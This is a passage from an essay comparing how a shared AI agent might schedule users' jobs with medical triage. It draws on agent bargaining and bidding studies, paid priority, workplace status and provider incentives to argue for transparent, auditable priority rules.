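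Personal agents could even bargain over everything. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two agents that controlled the same generators and batteries. One agent's goal was cheap power, and the other's was to save fuel and keep the batteries charged. The agents bargained directly, went through a mediator or followed a fixed formula that gave more weight to whichever side had compromised. Over 20 trials, the three methods ended at similar settings on average. In one trial, direct bargaining took five rounds and mediation took nine, while the formula produced no agreement in ten rounds and fell back on a weighted average. Bargaining may therefore be quicker, but agents can compromise on a battery setting between their two preferences, which isn't possible with a three-hour job. A fixed rule is also easier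 to audit than a conversation.

Compute is for sale, unlike livers. Jack and Priya's unfinished jobs need a total of seven hours, which would cost the company $70 at $10 an hour. That is less than the cost of a meeting to discuss the weights, so the company has less reason to rank users elaborately. Congress similarly made Seattle's committee unnecessary by paying for dialysis. But Jack's job also needs a fourth review, which the company can't buy by noon. The medical lessons about lasting shortages therefore apply much more to human review than to compute.

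Unlike buying more capacity, paying to go first makes someone else wait longer if the provider adds no chips. Paid priority strengthens the old objection to queues that favour people with money.

Users come back to an AI agent with new requests, so the agent can make up for a loss today by helping that user sooner tomorrow. If one user takes three hours of the agent's time on Tuesday, he gets lower priority for the rest of the week. A patient who misses a liver, by contrast, may die before another is offered. The case for lotteries and for long deliberation over each decision is therefore weaker for an agent than in medicine, but the lessons about gaming matter more, because people who use a queue every day learn its weak points.

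Taking turns evens out over time only if people expect to meet again. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), AI agents bid for shares of a network over ten rounds. Each agent received a share in proportion to its bid and paid what it had bid. With two agents who each valued the whole network at 2, selfish play led both to bid 0.5, leaving each a profit of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each would still get half the network but make a profit of 0.9. The agents moved towards low bids, but their instructions had explained the advantage of doing so. Cooperation weakened as the last round approached, and larger groups fell short of the best joint result when agents could see only the total of the bids. A shared agent should therefore show people how much time each of them has had, where privacy allows. It also can't make up for a contractor's wait by promising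 time next week if the contractor leaves on Friday.

Unlike patients on a waiting list, colleagues often have unequal standing. A director can legitimately decide that client work comes before research, because setting the company's priorities is part of the job. This weakens the medical rule that status shouldn't count, but it doesn't mean the director's own slides should run first. The director could be allowed to change the priority weights openly and for everyone, while the agent logs any request to move a single job as an exception. Seattle's lesson that patients shouldn't be ranked by social worth still applies to how the agent ranks individual jobs.

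A bad triage officer harms the patients on that officer's shift. If thousands of companies use the same model to read requests, a fault in it can give the same kind of job the wrong priority in all of them on the same day. In medicine, the UK liver score similarly put young adults at a disadvantage in every hospital that used it. OpenAI's metering error reached most GPT-6.2 users at once. The error happened to favour them, and OpenAI could correct it for everyone together, which the transplant network cannot do across its 55 procurement organisations. Shared errors strengthen the case for testing a rule on past requests before anyone depends on it. They also make appeals a weaker safeguard, because each appeal corrects one case and leaves the fault in place everywhere else.

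The provider also has money at stake, because it sets the limit, measures usage and sells extra credits to people who run out. Transplant hospitals and procurement organisations have financial interests too, but the network doesn't sell places on the list. More than any other difference, the provider's financial interest strengthens the lessons about public reasons and outside audits. A limit can still be fair to other customers, as Anthropic argued about the subscriber who used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of Claude for $200. An auditor could test that kind of argument by checking how busy the provider's machines were when users hit their limits, since a shortage of compute wasn't the reason if half of them were idle.
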